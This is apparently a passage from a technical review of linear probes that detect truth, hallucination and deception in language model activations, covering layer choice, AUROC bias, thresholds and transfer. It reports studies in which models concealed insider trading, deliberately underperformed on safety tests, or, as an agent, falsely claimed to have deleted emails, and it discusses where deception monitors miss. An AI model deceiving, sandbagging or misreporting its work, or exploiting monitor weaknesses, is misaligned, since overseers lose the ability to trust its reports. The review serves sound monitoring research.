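The horizontal axis represents something that varies a lot among claims but has little to do with truth, such as the topic or the country named. The two averages are 2 apart on both axes, which is only 0.6 standard deviations horizontally but 4.9 vertically, so the vertical coordinate is a much better guide to truth.

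Each true claim in the example lies exactly (2, 2) from one of the false claims. If we treat each such pair as two versions of the same sentence, the difference of means, (2, 2), is how the activation changes when a false claim becomes true. This direction always ranks a true claim above its false partner and fails only when comparing claims on different topics. Marks and Tegmark use a similar picture to argue that logistic regression can miss the direction in which a model represents truth, because it tilts away from that direction to avoid interference from any other feature that overlaps with it. In this example, logistic regression without a penalty tends towards (1, 16), the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, which is close to the corrected direction.

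These six points are also the training points, so the AUROC of 1 doesn't measure how well the probe separates new claims. The covariance matrix comes from only six points, and another six might give a quite different matrix.

### When dimensions outnumber examples

Real probes have far more coordinates than this and are often fit to fewer claims than coordinates. Poulis and colleagues fit some of their probes to 1,116 claims with 4,096 coordinates each. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used 444 programming tasks with 2,560 coordinates each.

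Since such a probe can generally fit any labelling of its training claims, the loss in logistic regression has no minimum. Once the probe separates the classes, doubling w and b doubles every score and brings the loss closer to zero, and this can be repeated indefinitely. The penalty gives a single finite solution and also affects its direction. If λ is very large and the classes are balanced, the solution is approximately (μ₊ − μ₋)/(4λ), which points the same way as the difference of means. As λ shrinks towards zero, the solution turns towards the direction with the widest gap between the classes, which in high dimensions can depend heavily on quirks of a few training claims.

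Researchers usually choose the penalty strength by cross-validation. They divide the training claims into, say, five parts, fit the probe on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been used for scoring. Ying and colleagues tried strengths from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁴ and chose 10⁻⁴. Values are hard to compare between papers because some software uses a constant C that gets smaller as the penalty gets stronger, and the effect of a given value depends on how the activations are scaled.

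The covariance correction has a similar problem. With n training claims, the covariance matrix has a rank of at most n − 2. For 1,116 claims in 4,096 dimensions, it therefore contains no information about at least 2,982 directions and has no inverse. One remedy is to add a small constant to every variance. Another is to fit the probe only on the leading principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Di Cicco keeps enough components to account for 95 percent of the variance.

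Keeping too few principal components can discard the signal. In Bürger and colleagues' data, the two directions most closely related to truth account for only about 10 percent of the variance in the raw activations. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) fitted probes to honest and deceptive answers from four Gemma 3 models. AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 with only the first principal component and was at least 0.977 with ten. A logistic regression on ten components still produces one weight vector, and therefore one direction in the original space, so these results don't support Kumar's argument against a single direction for deception. The experiment shows that this direction is not the one with the most variance.

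### Choosing the layer

The simplest method is to fit a probe at every layer and compare the probes on held-out claims. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by cross-validation within the training set and chooses the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. It uses difference-of-means probes for the search because they are quick to fit.

On simple claims, though, many layers may score almost perfectly, so the held-out score can't be used to separate good layers from bad ones. In the early layers that Poulis and colleagues examined, probes ranked plain claims almost perfectly but ranked negated ones backwards. Von Klinski and colleagues applied the earliest-best-layer rule to existing lie detectors on Llama 3.3 70B. It picked a layer near the middle of the network for most of them, but layers 4 and 5 for two. They replaced these with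 layers 22 and 36, which did best on a separate set of role-play lies, and acknowledged that this gave the two probes an advantage.

A better validation set contains a different kind of claim from the training set. Ying and colleagues chose their layer, fitting method and way of combining tokens by how well probes transferred between five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds. This may make their scores for transfer among those five kinds slightly too high, but it doesn't affect their tests on lies that played no part in the choice.

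The best layer can also be uncertain. When Kumar resampled the data, the 95 percent interval for the best layer in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, which has 34 layers, ran from layer 1 to layer 32. A researcher can avoid the search by fixing the layer in advance, as Wang did at two-thirds of the network's depth. A later sweep showed that AUROC at this depth was at most 0.013 below that of the best layer for each of the three models.

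Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B using a variance ratio, which requires no probe. For each coordinate, they divided the variance between the two class means by the variance within the classes, then averaged the ratios over all coordinates. When the classes are the same size, the variance between the means is a quarter of the squared distance between them. In the worked example, this variance is 1 on both axes, so the ratios are 1/(32/3) ≈ 0.09 and 1/(1/6) = 6, which average about 3.05.

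The ratio is quick to compute but only a rough guide, because it treats coordinates one at a time, and the coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Rotating the axes in the example by 45 degrees lowers the average ratio to 0.21, although the points are just as easy to separate. Poulis and colleagues also found that the ratio peaked at different layers for different tasks, so a layer chosen with claims about cities may not suit arithmetic.

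Unlike the other two methods, activation patching favours layers that affect the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark used it to locate a group of influential activations at the end of the claim, then chose the deepest layer in that group, which was layer 15 in LLaMA-2-13B. The method requires a run of the model for each combination of layer and token, and pairs of prompts that match token for token. The model must also be able to answer the question, because otherwise there is no answer to shift.

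### Why the best layer on the test set inflates AUROC

An AUROC measured on a limited number of claims is partly due to chance. Choosing the layer with the highest test score favours layers that happened to do well on those claims, so the selected layer's score tends to be higher than the same probe would get on new claims.

Suppose a model has 32 layers and the probe's real AUROC is 0.80 at every one of them. If each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest of the 32 will be about 0.84 on average. The extra 0.04 comes entirely from choosing the highest measurement. Choosing the probe's sign after seeing the test results causes the same problem, because flipping the sign turns any AUROC below 0.5 into one above it.

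The bias is usually smaller than in this example, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and therefore make similar errors. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared the peak layer with a layer chosen on held-out data, among twelve layers per model. Accuracy was 0.001 to 0.019 higher at the peak layer, depending on the task. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports differences of +0.005 and −0.026 between ordinary and more careful validation, but its search varied the number of dimensions, not the layer, so it gives little evidence about choosing layers.

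A bias of this size matters when the gap between two methods is just as small. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) probed models that write code by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. For one model, the probe reached 0.842 at its best layer, against 0.838 for a measure of the model's own confidence. They say they used the same scores to choose the layer and to report the result. The comparison covered only 19 programming problems, so the choice of layer alone could account for the probe's lead, and they accordingly report no consistent advantage for it.

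Nested cross-validation removes the bias without setting aside a permanent validation set. Di Cicco trained a probe to predict, before a model had written any code, whether its code would pass the tests. He split the tasks 80/20 at random 50 times. Within each 80 percent he used five-fold cross-validation to choose the layer and the penalty, then refitted the probe and scored the remaining 20 percent once. The average AUROC was 0.881. Layer 30 was chosen in 16 of the 50 splits, and each of the other seven candidates was chosen at least twice. The average therefore describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, rather than one particular probe.

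### A probe that allows for negation

A careful choice of layer does not solve every problem with negated claims. Bürger and colleagues addressed them by changing what the fit estimates. They collected claims on six topics, each in a plain and a negated version, and modelled the activation of claim j in dataset i as

h ≈ μᵢ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μᵢ is the average activation in the dataset, τ is +1 for true claims and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for plain claims and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a truth direction that reverses when the sentence contains "not". Subtracting μᵢ removes differences between topics like those that spoiled the difference of means in the worked example.

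The two vectors have a simple solution when the data are balanced. Let D₁ be the difference of means (true minus false) among plain claims, and D₂ the same difference among negated claims. The model implies D₁ = 2(t_G + t_P) and D₂ = 2(t_G − t_P), so

t_G = (D₁ + D₂)/4 and t_P = (D₁ − D₂)/4

For instance, let t_G = (0, 1) and t_P = (2, 0). Then D₁ is (4, 2) and D₂ is (−4, 2). A probe fitted only to plain claims would use the direction (4, 2). It would score the average true negated claim 12 points below the average false one, because 4 × (−4) + 2 × 2 = −12, and so would tend to rank false negated claims above true ones. Along t_G, true claims score 2 points higher than false ones on average in both groups.

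Bürger and colleagues then built a classifier in four steps:

1. Estimate t_G as above.
2. Fit a polarity direction by logistic regression, with plain and negated as the two labels instead of true and false.
3. Reduce each activation to two numbers, its dot products with t_G and with the polarity direction.
4. Fit a second logistic regression to these two numbers, with true and false as the labels.

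The classifier uses the polarity direction because plain and negated claims need slightly different thresholds along t_G. This direction differs from t_P, which describes how the difference between true and false depends on negation. The final classifier is still a linear probe, since a weighted sum of two dot products is a dot product with a single vector. Unlike in an ordinary linear probe, this vector must lie in a plane defined by two directions with known meanings, so the second regression fits only two weights and a bias.

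On topics left out of training, this classifier was 93.9 percent accurate, about the same as ordinary logistic regression trained on the same plain and negated claims (94.6 percent) and slightly better than the difference of means (92.2 percent). Much of the benefit on these topics therefore seems to come from including negated claims in the training set. After Bürger and colleagues removed t_G and t_P from the activations, a new direction still separated true from false claims about cities but failed on other topics. They concluded that some features correlate with truth only within one topic, so they used equal numbers of claims from each topic to keep any single one from dominating t_G.

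## Reported AUROC on familiar kinds of claim, and what it means at a threshold

Published AUROC values run from about 0.69 to 1.00 when researchers test a probe on the kind of claim it was fitted to, or a closely related kind. The lowest is from *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026), which tried to identify medical claims that rest on weak evidence. The highest are for Aiersilan's simple facts and Kumar's honest and deceptive answers. Three other studies chose targets closer to practical use. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) looked for invented names, dates and citations, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) scored deceptive answers, and *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026)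 scored false reports by AI agents. *Social Priors* (2026) applied one truth direction to 15 versions of the same model.

| Study | Year | Model | Claims | Supplied or generated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tayebi Arasteh | 2026 | 22 open models | Medical claims with weak evidence | Supplied | 0.69 |
| Obeso and colleagues | 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | Invented entities in long answers | Generated | 0.87 |
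| Aiersilan | 2026 | Three models, 7B to 8B | TruthfulQA answers | Supplied | 0.90–0.92 |
| Aiersilan | 2026 | Same three | FEVER claims | Supplied | 0.92–0.96 |
| Obeso and colleagues | 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | Short trivia answers | Generated | 0.95 |
| *Social Priors* | 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 15 versions | True and false statements | Supplied | 0.94–1.00 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | Deceptive answers | Generated | 0.96–0.999 |
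| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | GLM-4.7-Flash | False reports by Gemini agents | Supplied | 0.98 |
| Aiersilan | 2026 | Same three | HaluEval-QA answers | Supplied | 0.997–0.998 |
| Kumar | 2026 | Gemma 3, 1B to 27B | Honest and deceptive answers | Generated | 0.998–1.000 |
| Aiersilan | 2026 | Same three | Simple facts from templates | Supplied | 0.998–1.00 |

The tasks differ too much in difficulty for the table to rank the probes. Much of the difference depends on whether the claim's text and the model's knowledge are enough to settle the label. Any competent model has enough information to reject "The capital of France is Berlin", but the strength of the evidence behind a medical claim depends on trials that the claim may not describe.

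The way researchers build the two classes also affects the score. HaluEval-QA supplies a passage to check the answer against. When a prompt tells a model to lie, later activations can reflect the instruction as well as the lie. A probe on long answers has neither the passage nor the instruction to help it, and Llama 3.3 70B's score drops from 0.95 on short trivia answers to 0.87 on long ones. Aiersilan's scores are also for the best of 29 or 33 layers on test sets of 80 claims, so they include some of the upward bias described earlier.

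### Sentences that a source doesn't support

The table omits two studies of familiar claims because they report other measures. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, studied sentences that contradict or go beyond a source text. They joined the source and a continuation into one document, ran a frozen model over it and fitted a logistic probe to the activation at the last full stop. The detector works on text from any generator because the frozen model need not have written the continuation.

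Two of their datasets contain news summaries, with 1,000 examples each. A GPT-4.1 model replaced one sentence in a summary, either with a sentence that used only information from the article or with one that included an invented detail. Since the same model wrote both kinds, the probe couldn't succeed by telling human prose from machine prose. The two kinds may still differ in other ways, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the detector's scores. The third dataset, ContraTales, has 2,000 short stories. Each opens with a sentence stating a fact, and in the hallucinated version the last sentence contradicts it, as when a bald character goes for a haircut.

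Their measure is F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged sentences that are hallucinated) and recall R (the share of hallucinated sentences that the detector flags):

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

The probe's F1 was 0.99 and 0.97 on the two news sets and 0.75 on ContraTales. On news, the best alternative was Lookback Lens, a classifier built on attention patterns, which scored 5 to 8 points lower. If half the examples are hallucinated, a detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67, because its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. The 0.75 on ContraTales is therefore a modest result, and a simple measure of word overlap, at 0.66, did no better than flagging every story.

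The gap between news and stories gives a clue to what the probe detects. An invented detail in news usually adds a name or number that the article lacks, whereas a haircut in a story is wrong only in combination with an earlier sentence. O'Neill and colleagues also ran the probe over a million passages of unrelated text, and the passages it scored as least hallucinated were very repetitive. This is consistent with the probe's direction partly measuring how much a text repeats what came before.

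Larger models did better on the stories, and Gemma-2-27B reached 0.84. Two rounds of further training on 1,000 correct story endings raised Gemma-2-9B's score from 0.75 to 0.89. If some of those endings came from the test portion, part of the gain could be due to the model having already seen them.

### Invented entities in long answers

Summaries with one altered sentence are simpler than chatbot answers, which often mix right and wrong details. Obeso and colleagues therefore prompted models to write long, detailed answers and labelled individual entities in them, such as names, dates and citations. Claude Sonnet 4 marked the entities, searched the web for each one and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinated.

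Every token in an entity receives the entity's label, although often only one token is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final digits may be wrong. The training loss therefore has one term that covers all tokens and another that covers only the highest-scoring token in each entity, and the weight shifts from the first to the second during training. At test time, an entity's score is its highest token score. The probe takes its input from a layer 95 percent of the way through the model. The main training set contained about 25,000 answers from five models.

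For comparison, they used semantic entropy, which samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing and measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the groups. They also trained a larger probe with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to the layers below the probe. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The first number in each cell is the AUROC, and the second is the share of hallucinations caught when the detector wrongly flags 10 percent of correct items.

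| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |
| Maths solutions | 0.79, 40% | 0.86, 69% | 0.88, 65% |

The linear probe clearly leads on long answers, but the comparison is closer on short ones. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities beat the probe on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.92. Training on the same kind of answer also matters more than the trivia scores indicate, since probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

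The LoRA probe is more accurate, but its adapters change the model's activations, so its score is not evidence about what the original model represents. The adapters can also change the model's answers. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities largely solved this problem. With the penalty, Llama 3.1 8B maintained its general test scores and the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.89.

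Errors in the labels limit all these figures. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84 percent of them. In a controlled test with errors planted in Wikipedia passages, Claude found 729 of the 904 errors and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged entities. If the labels on real answers were equally unreliable and the mistakes were random, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of at most about 0.82 by the label-noise formula given earlier, whatever the share of invented entities. The linear probe scored 0.87, so either Claude labels real answers more accurately than it labelled the test passages, or the probe has partly learned which entities Claude tends to flag.

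Obeso and colleagues also used the LoRA probe to decide when Llama 3.3 70B should decline to answer short factual questions. If any token scored above a threshold, the system cut off the answer and declined to respond. Without this intervention, the model attempted about 80 percent of the questions and got fewer than 30 percent of those right. Stricter thresholds raised its accuracy on the questions it answered, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. They concluded that the method wasn't ready for production.

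### When the label depends on outside evidence

Fact-checkers often judge claims that no model could assess from memory. In *Latent Fact-Checking*, Barcelos, Parraga and colleagues (2026) tested a probe-like method on such claims, using 11 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. For each claim, they wrote two prompts that ended in a fixed answer, one calling the claim true and the other false, and randomised whether A or B stood for "true". They then found a direction by subtracting the average activation for one answer from the average for the other. Both prompts contain the same claim, so this direction reflects the difference between the two answers, not between true and false claims.

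They then ran each model on the bare claim, projected the last token's activation onto this direction and passed the result to a small neural network. The network is nonlinear, but it receives only one number per claim, so it can only set which ranges of that number count as false. For each dataset, they used 200 claims for fitting and choosing the layer, and 100 for testing.

Two of the datasets contain claims with fact-checkers' verdicts. LIAR has short political statements, and FACTors has claims from 39 fact-checking organisations. Accuracy on these ranged from 0.61 to 0.79, and the method beat both prompts, one with worked examples and one without, in 21 of 22 comparisons. The paper's text and its results table disagree about which scores belong to which dataset, so only the combined range is safe to quote. With 100 test claims, an accuracy of 0.7 has a standard error of almost 0.05.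 Leads of a point or two could therefore be chance, but several of the smaller models gained more than 15 points, which chance can't easily explain.

The method failed on the third dataset, AVeriTeC, where the verdicts rest on evidence that fact-checkers found on the web. Accuracy was between 52 and 69 percent, and the better of the two prompts beat the method for six of the 11 models. In models of about a billion parameters, going from 10 to 200 training claims raised accuracy on FACTors from about 60 to 75 percent, but accuracy on AVeriTeC stayed between 55 and 60 percent. Barcelos and colleagues attribute this mainly to the labels, since a false claim can sound plausible and only outside evidence can settle it. They also note that AVeriTeC has a higher proportion of refuted claims and more variety in topic and length, which may have made the direction noisier.

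### Deceptive answers

Lies should be easier to detect in one respect, because the model already represents the relevant fact. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on simple factual statements that followed a system prompt asking for honesty or deception. They truncated each statement and used the activations of the last few remaining tokens. The statement is the same under both prompts, so any difference in the activations comes from the instruction.

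They scored each full answer by averaging the probe's scores over its tokens. They tested the probe on answers from Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic situations, including some in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety tests. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold meant to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat replies, they reported that the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers. This detection rate is more useful than the AUROC to anyone who wants to run a monitor, but it proved much more fragile.

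### From ranking to flagging

Besides ranking answers, a monitor needs a threshold, and someone must act on every answer that scores above it. The AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate (the share of positives caught) against the false-positive rate (the share of negatives wrongly flagged) across thresholds. A stricter threshold lowers both rates, so researchers often fix the false-positive rate, commonly at 1 percent, and report the detection rate at that point.

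AUROC gives little information about detection at false-positive rates below 1 percent. It equals the average detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100 percent, and rates below 1 percent make up only a hundredth of that range. A detector that catches nothing at those rates can still have an AUROC of 0.99.

For example, suppose a detector scores 1,000 lies and 1,000 honest answers, and 20 of the honest answers score above every lie while the rest score below every lie. Of the million pairs of one lie and one honest answer, 20,000 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.98. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the threshold falls among those 20 honest answers, and the detector catches no lies. Suppose instead that 20 of the lies score below every honest answer and the rest score above. The AUROC is again 0.98, but this detector can catch 98 percent of the lies with no false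 alarms.

Real scores usually fall between these extremes. A convenient reference is a model in which the scores of each class follow a bell curve, with the same spread for both and the averages d standard deviations apart. The difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's then has an average of d and a variance of 2, so

AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and detection rate = Φ(d − z)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, and z is the threshold measured in standard deviations above the negatives' average. For a false-positive rate of 1 percent, z is 2.33.

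| AUROC | Detection at 1% false positives | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6% | 18% | 29% |
| 0.80 | 13% | 32% | 46% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 57% | 70% |
| 0.96 | 56% | 80% | 88% |
| 0.98 | 72% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 95% | 98% |

Some published results come close to these figures. The truth direction in *Social Priors*, estimated with Bürger and colleagues' method from claims about cities and translations, had a median AUROC of 0.96 on 200 new statements, with a median detection rate of 50 percent at 1 percent false positives and 76 percent at 5 percent. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe caught 65 percent of invented entities at 10 percent false positives, close to the 62 percent the model predicts from the probe's AUROC of 0.87. The model predicts that the same probe would catch less than a quarter of them at 1 percent false positives.

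Two detectors can also rank differently at a chosen threshold than they do by AUROC. On maths solutions, Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probe had a slightly higher AUROC than the linear probe but caught fewer errors at a 10 percent false positive rate.

### A corrected threshold

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' detection rates only after copying a discrepancy between that paper and its code. The probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of those averages across the ordinary replies used for calibration. The code instead took the 99th percentile of the individual token scores from all the replies. With the threshold corrected, detection on Roleplaying, one of the test sets, fell from 96 to 73.2 percent.

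Correcting the threshold lowered detection, so the pooled threshold must have been too low and the original false-positive rate must have been above 1 percent. This is surprising because individual token scores usually vary more than averages, so pooling them would normally make the threshold too high, and correcting it would raise detection.

Differences in length could produce this. Suppose the calibration set has 980 replies of 200 tokens and 20 replies of five tokens, and the short ones happen to score highest. The short replies contribute only 100 of the 196,100 tokens, so the long replies determine the pooled threshold. All 20 short replies average above it, which gives a false-positive rate of 2 percent. Setting the threshold from reply averages instead would place it higher, among the short replies' scores, because the ten highest averages all belong to short replies.

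The correction doesn't affect the AUROC, which involves no threshold. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026), a study of Chinese models that avoid political topics, also reproduced the probe and reported an AUROC of 0.963 on Roleplaying, with a detection rate of 86.7 percent at 1 percent false positives. Published detection rates for essentially the same method on the same test set therefore range from 73 to 96 percent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small choices, such as which layer to use, changed the detection rate a great deal.

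Cooney and colleagues then fitted the probe to 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. They prompted the models to lie about trivia questions that the models could answer correctly, and set the threshold to flag 1 percent of ordinary replies. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate (the share of lies flagged) and the share of honest answers not flagged. The median was 0.84, and scores ranged from 0.64 for Qwen3-4B to 0.95 for models such as GLM-4.7. If the false-positive rate on the honest trivia answers was also 1 percent, a balanced accuracy of 0.84 means a detection rate of about 69 percent. More capable models tended to score higher, so results from small models may understate how well the method works on larger ones, at least when a prompt asks the model to lie.

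### False reports by agents

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark for AI agents gives a more extreme example of a high AUROC with poor detection. The agents carry out 477 everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment applications. Each task adds some pressure to mislead the user, such as an instruction from someone in authority, a corrupted file or a limit on queries. Gemini 3.8 Flash then audits the agent's reports by comparing them with the record of what it did. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread. The auditor labels an explicit false claim like this as falsification, leaving out a known problem as concealment, and evasive wording as equivocation.

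Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to get activations. They fitted a logistic probe for each label at layer 27, using real runs and invented dialogues, and scored each run by its highest-scoring token. They tested the probes on real runs by Gemini agents. The table shows the results for the falsification probe alone and for a combined detector that flags a run if any of the three probes does.

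| Detector | Deceptive runs | Other runs | AUROC | Detection at 1% false positives | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 | 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three | 39 | 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

Under the bell-curve model, an AUROC of 0.979 would correspond to a detection rate of about 70 percent at 1 percent false positives, but the falsification probe caught 7 of 37 runs (19 percent). Casademunt and colleagues' version of the deception probe had a slightly lower AUROC and caught more than four times the share of its targets, though on a different task.

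The detection rate is imprecise, since 21 catches in 37 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 41 to 71 percent. It is also measured per run, while the false-positive rate is measured per turn, using turns in which the agent did nothing deceptive. An agent's run averages 16 turns, and one false alarm is enough to flag the whole run, so the probe could flag well over 2 percent of honest runs.

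If the AUROC compares whole runs, as the counts of 37 and 295 suggest, it limits how far above 2 percent the share of honest runs flagged can be. At the 2 percent threshold, the probe misses 43.2 percent of the false reports. Each missed report scores below every flagged honest run, so all of these pairs are in the wrong order. If x is the share of honest runs flagged, these pairs make up 0.432x of all pairs. An AUROC of 0.979 means that 2.1 percent of all pairs are in the wrong order, so x is at most 0.021/0.432, or 4.9 percent.

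### How many flags are real

A low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms when the thing to be detected is rare. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers and one in every 1,000 is a lie, which makes 100 lies and 99,900 honest answers. With the corrected detection rate of 73.2 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a probe flags about 73 lies and 999 honest answers. Only 73 of the 1,072 flags are real, or about 7 percent. In general, if π is the share of answers that are lies,

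share of flags that are real = π × detection / (π × detection + (1 − π) × false positives)

The false-positive rate matters far more here than the detection rate. If the probe caught 96 percent of the lies, as in the original report, the share of flags that are real would rise only to about 9 percent. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.07 percent for half the flags to be real at 73.2 percent detection. In the bell-curve model, that requires an AUROC of about 0.996.

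A probe's precision depends just as much on the share of answers that are lies. In Zhang and colleagues' pressured tasks, the auditor judged 24.8 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs to be deceptive. If a quarter of the answers were lies, and a probe had 73.2 percent detection and 1 percent false positives, about 96 percent of its flags would be correct. Precision would be even higher on a test set with equal numbers of lies and honest answers, so precision measured there is a poor guide to how a monitor would perform in ordinary use, where lies may be rarer.

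A monitor can be worth running even if 93 percent of its flags are wrong. In the example, a reviewer who reads the 1,072 flagged answers finds 73 of the 100 lies, compared with about one in the same number of answers chosen at random. Whether that is good enough depends on the resources each check takes and on what happens after a flag. A person or a second detector that uses more compute could check the flagged 1 percent of traffic, but a system that blocks every flagged answer would stop about 14 honest ones for each lie.

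Checking that a probe meets such a standard takes far more honest examples than most studies use. In Zhang and colleagues' 295 honest runs, a false-positive rate of 1 percent would mean about three false alarms, and a rate of 0.07 percent would mean about 0.2. Seeing even ten false alarms at the lower rate would take roughly 14,000 honest answers, and they would need to resemble the answers the monitor will check in use.

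## How well probes transfer to other kinds of claim

People want to use probes on claims that nobody has labelled yet, which rarely resemble the training set. A transfer test imitates this by training a probe on one kind of claim and scoring it on another. Published results range from perfect rankings to rankings that are almost exactly backwards.

### Negated claims

The probes that Poulis and colleagues fitted to plain city facts ranked negated city facts backwards at layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the middle layers, probes fitted the same way ranked both plain and negated facts well.

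Bürger and colleagues' model of negation, with its general truth direction t_G and its direction t_P that reverses under negation, accounts for the pattern. A difference-of-means probe fitted to plain claims uses t_G + t_P, whereas true and false negated claims differ along t_G − t_P. On negated claims, the gap between the average true score and the average false score is therefore proportional to

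(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

The cross terms cancel, so only the lengths of t_G and t_P matter. The probe transfers to negated claims when t_G is longer and ranks them backwards when t_P is longer. When the lengths are equal, it can't separate the averages for true and false negated claims.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each vector explains. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of it and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, both explained about 0.33, and by layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P. If these shares are roughly proportional to the squared lengths, the formula puts the crossover near layer 12, between the layers where the probe failed and those where it recovered. The match is only approximate, because they used logistic regression rather than the difference of means.

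In this model, the coefficient of t_P is +1 for true plain claims and false negated ones, which in the city sentences are exactly those where the city lies in the country named. An early-layer probe could therefore be detecting that "Paris" and "France" belong together, regardless of the "not". Poulis and colleagues describe the early signal more loosely, as sentence polarity. They also point out that Bürger and colleagues worked at layer 12, so the two-dimensional plane found there may be a stage the language model passes through before reaching a single truth direction.

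How well a probe transfers depends on the model as well as the layer. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, fitted probes to plain claims on six topics in eight Llama models and tested them on negated versions of the same facts. The probes transferred on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that consistent truth directions emerge only in capable models.

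They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as transfer, which is a low bar. They also used only a single layer of each model, chosen by the variance ratio. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was layer 12, where t_G and t_P are about equally strong. The failures on two topics in that model may therefore come from the choice of layer rather than the model's limits. The same may be true of the weaker models, although they may also represent truth less consistently at every layer.

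### Claims that the model has to work out

Checking which country a city is in takes one step, while checking other claims requires intermediate results. Poulis and colleagues built nine sets of claims to test this difference. Besides the plain and negated sentences, they used pairs of facts joined by "and", counting claims ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list) and equations with one, two or three operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48".

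Probes could detect truth in early layers for single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts, but only in much later layers for arithmetic. At layer 12, a probe for one-operation sums had an AUROC of only about 0.65 on sums of the same kind. For counting claims, performance depended on the length of the list. With two cities, the probe was nearly perfect from the early to middle layers, presumably because the model can check the two facts separately without counting. With five cities, the signal appeared late and the AUROC levelled off at about 0.8. Most of that drop had already occurred with three cities.

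At layer 25, a probe fitted to plain city facts worked on negated and joined facts, but not on the longer counting claims. A probe fitted to the two-city lists scored 0.57 on the five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe fitted to the five-city lists. Fitting a probe to harder claims didn't help much, as a probe fitted to two-operation sums stayed below 0.65 on three-operation sums. In the other direction, a probe fitted to one-operation sums averaged 0.96 on the three sets of simple facts.

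The 0.82 shows that the five-city activations contain a usable signal that the two-city probe misses. It is less clear why the signal is so weak. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer the questions, and a model that miscounts the cities has no correct verdict to represent. Harder claims are also longer, so length could account for some of the drop. Poulis and colleagues saw the same boundary in all four models they tested, but the largest has only 9 billion parameters.

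### Asking the model to judge the claim

Most probing studies feed the model a sentence on its own. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before each sentence and "Answer:" after it, then refitted the probes. For the simple facts, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones. Probes fitted without the question also lost accuracy on activations collected with it, sharply at some layers. But different wordings of the question gave closely aligned directions.

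The question improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. Probes fitted to one-operation sums reached 1.0 on the simple facts, and those fitted to two-operation sums, which had transferred weakly, reached 0.96. In a control without "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the original. In another, with "Answer:" but a meaningless opening ("Green table running bright."), the direction moved less than with a real question, and transfer didn't improve.

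One explanation is that, after a question and the word "Answer:", the model is about to output "yes" or "no". The activation at that point may already encode this answer, which has the same form for arithmetic claims as for factual ones. Whatever the reason, a probe fitted without the question can't be relied on in a system that includes it in the prompt.

### From statements to questions and answers

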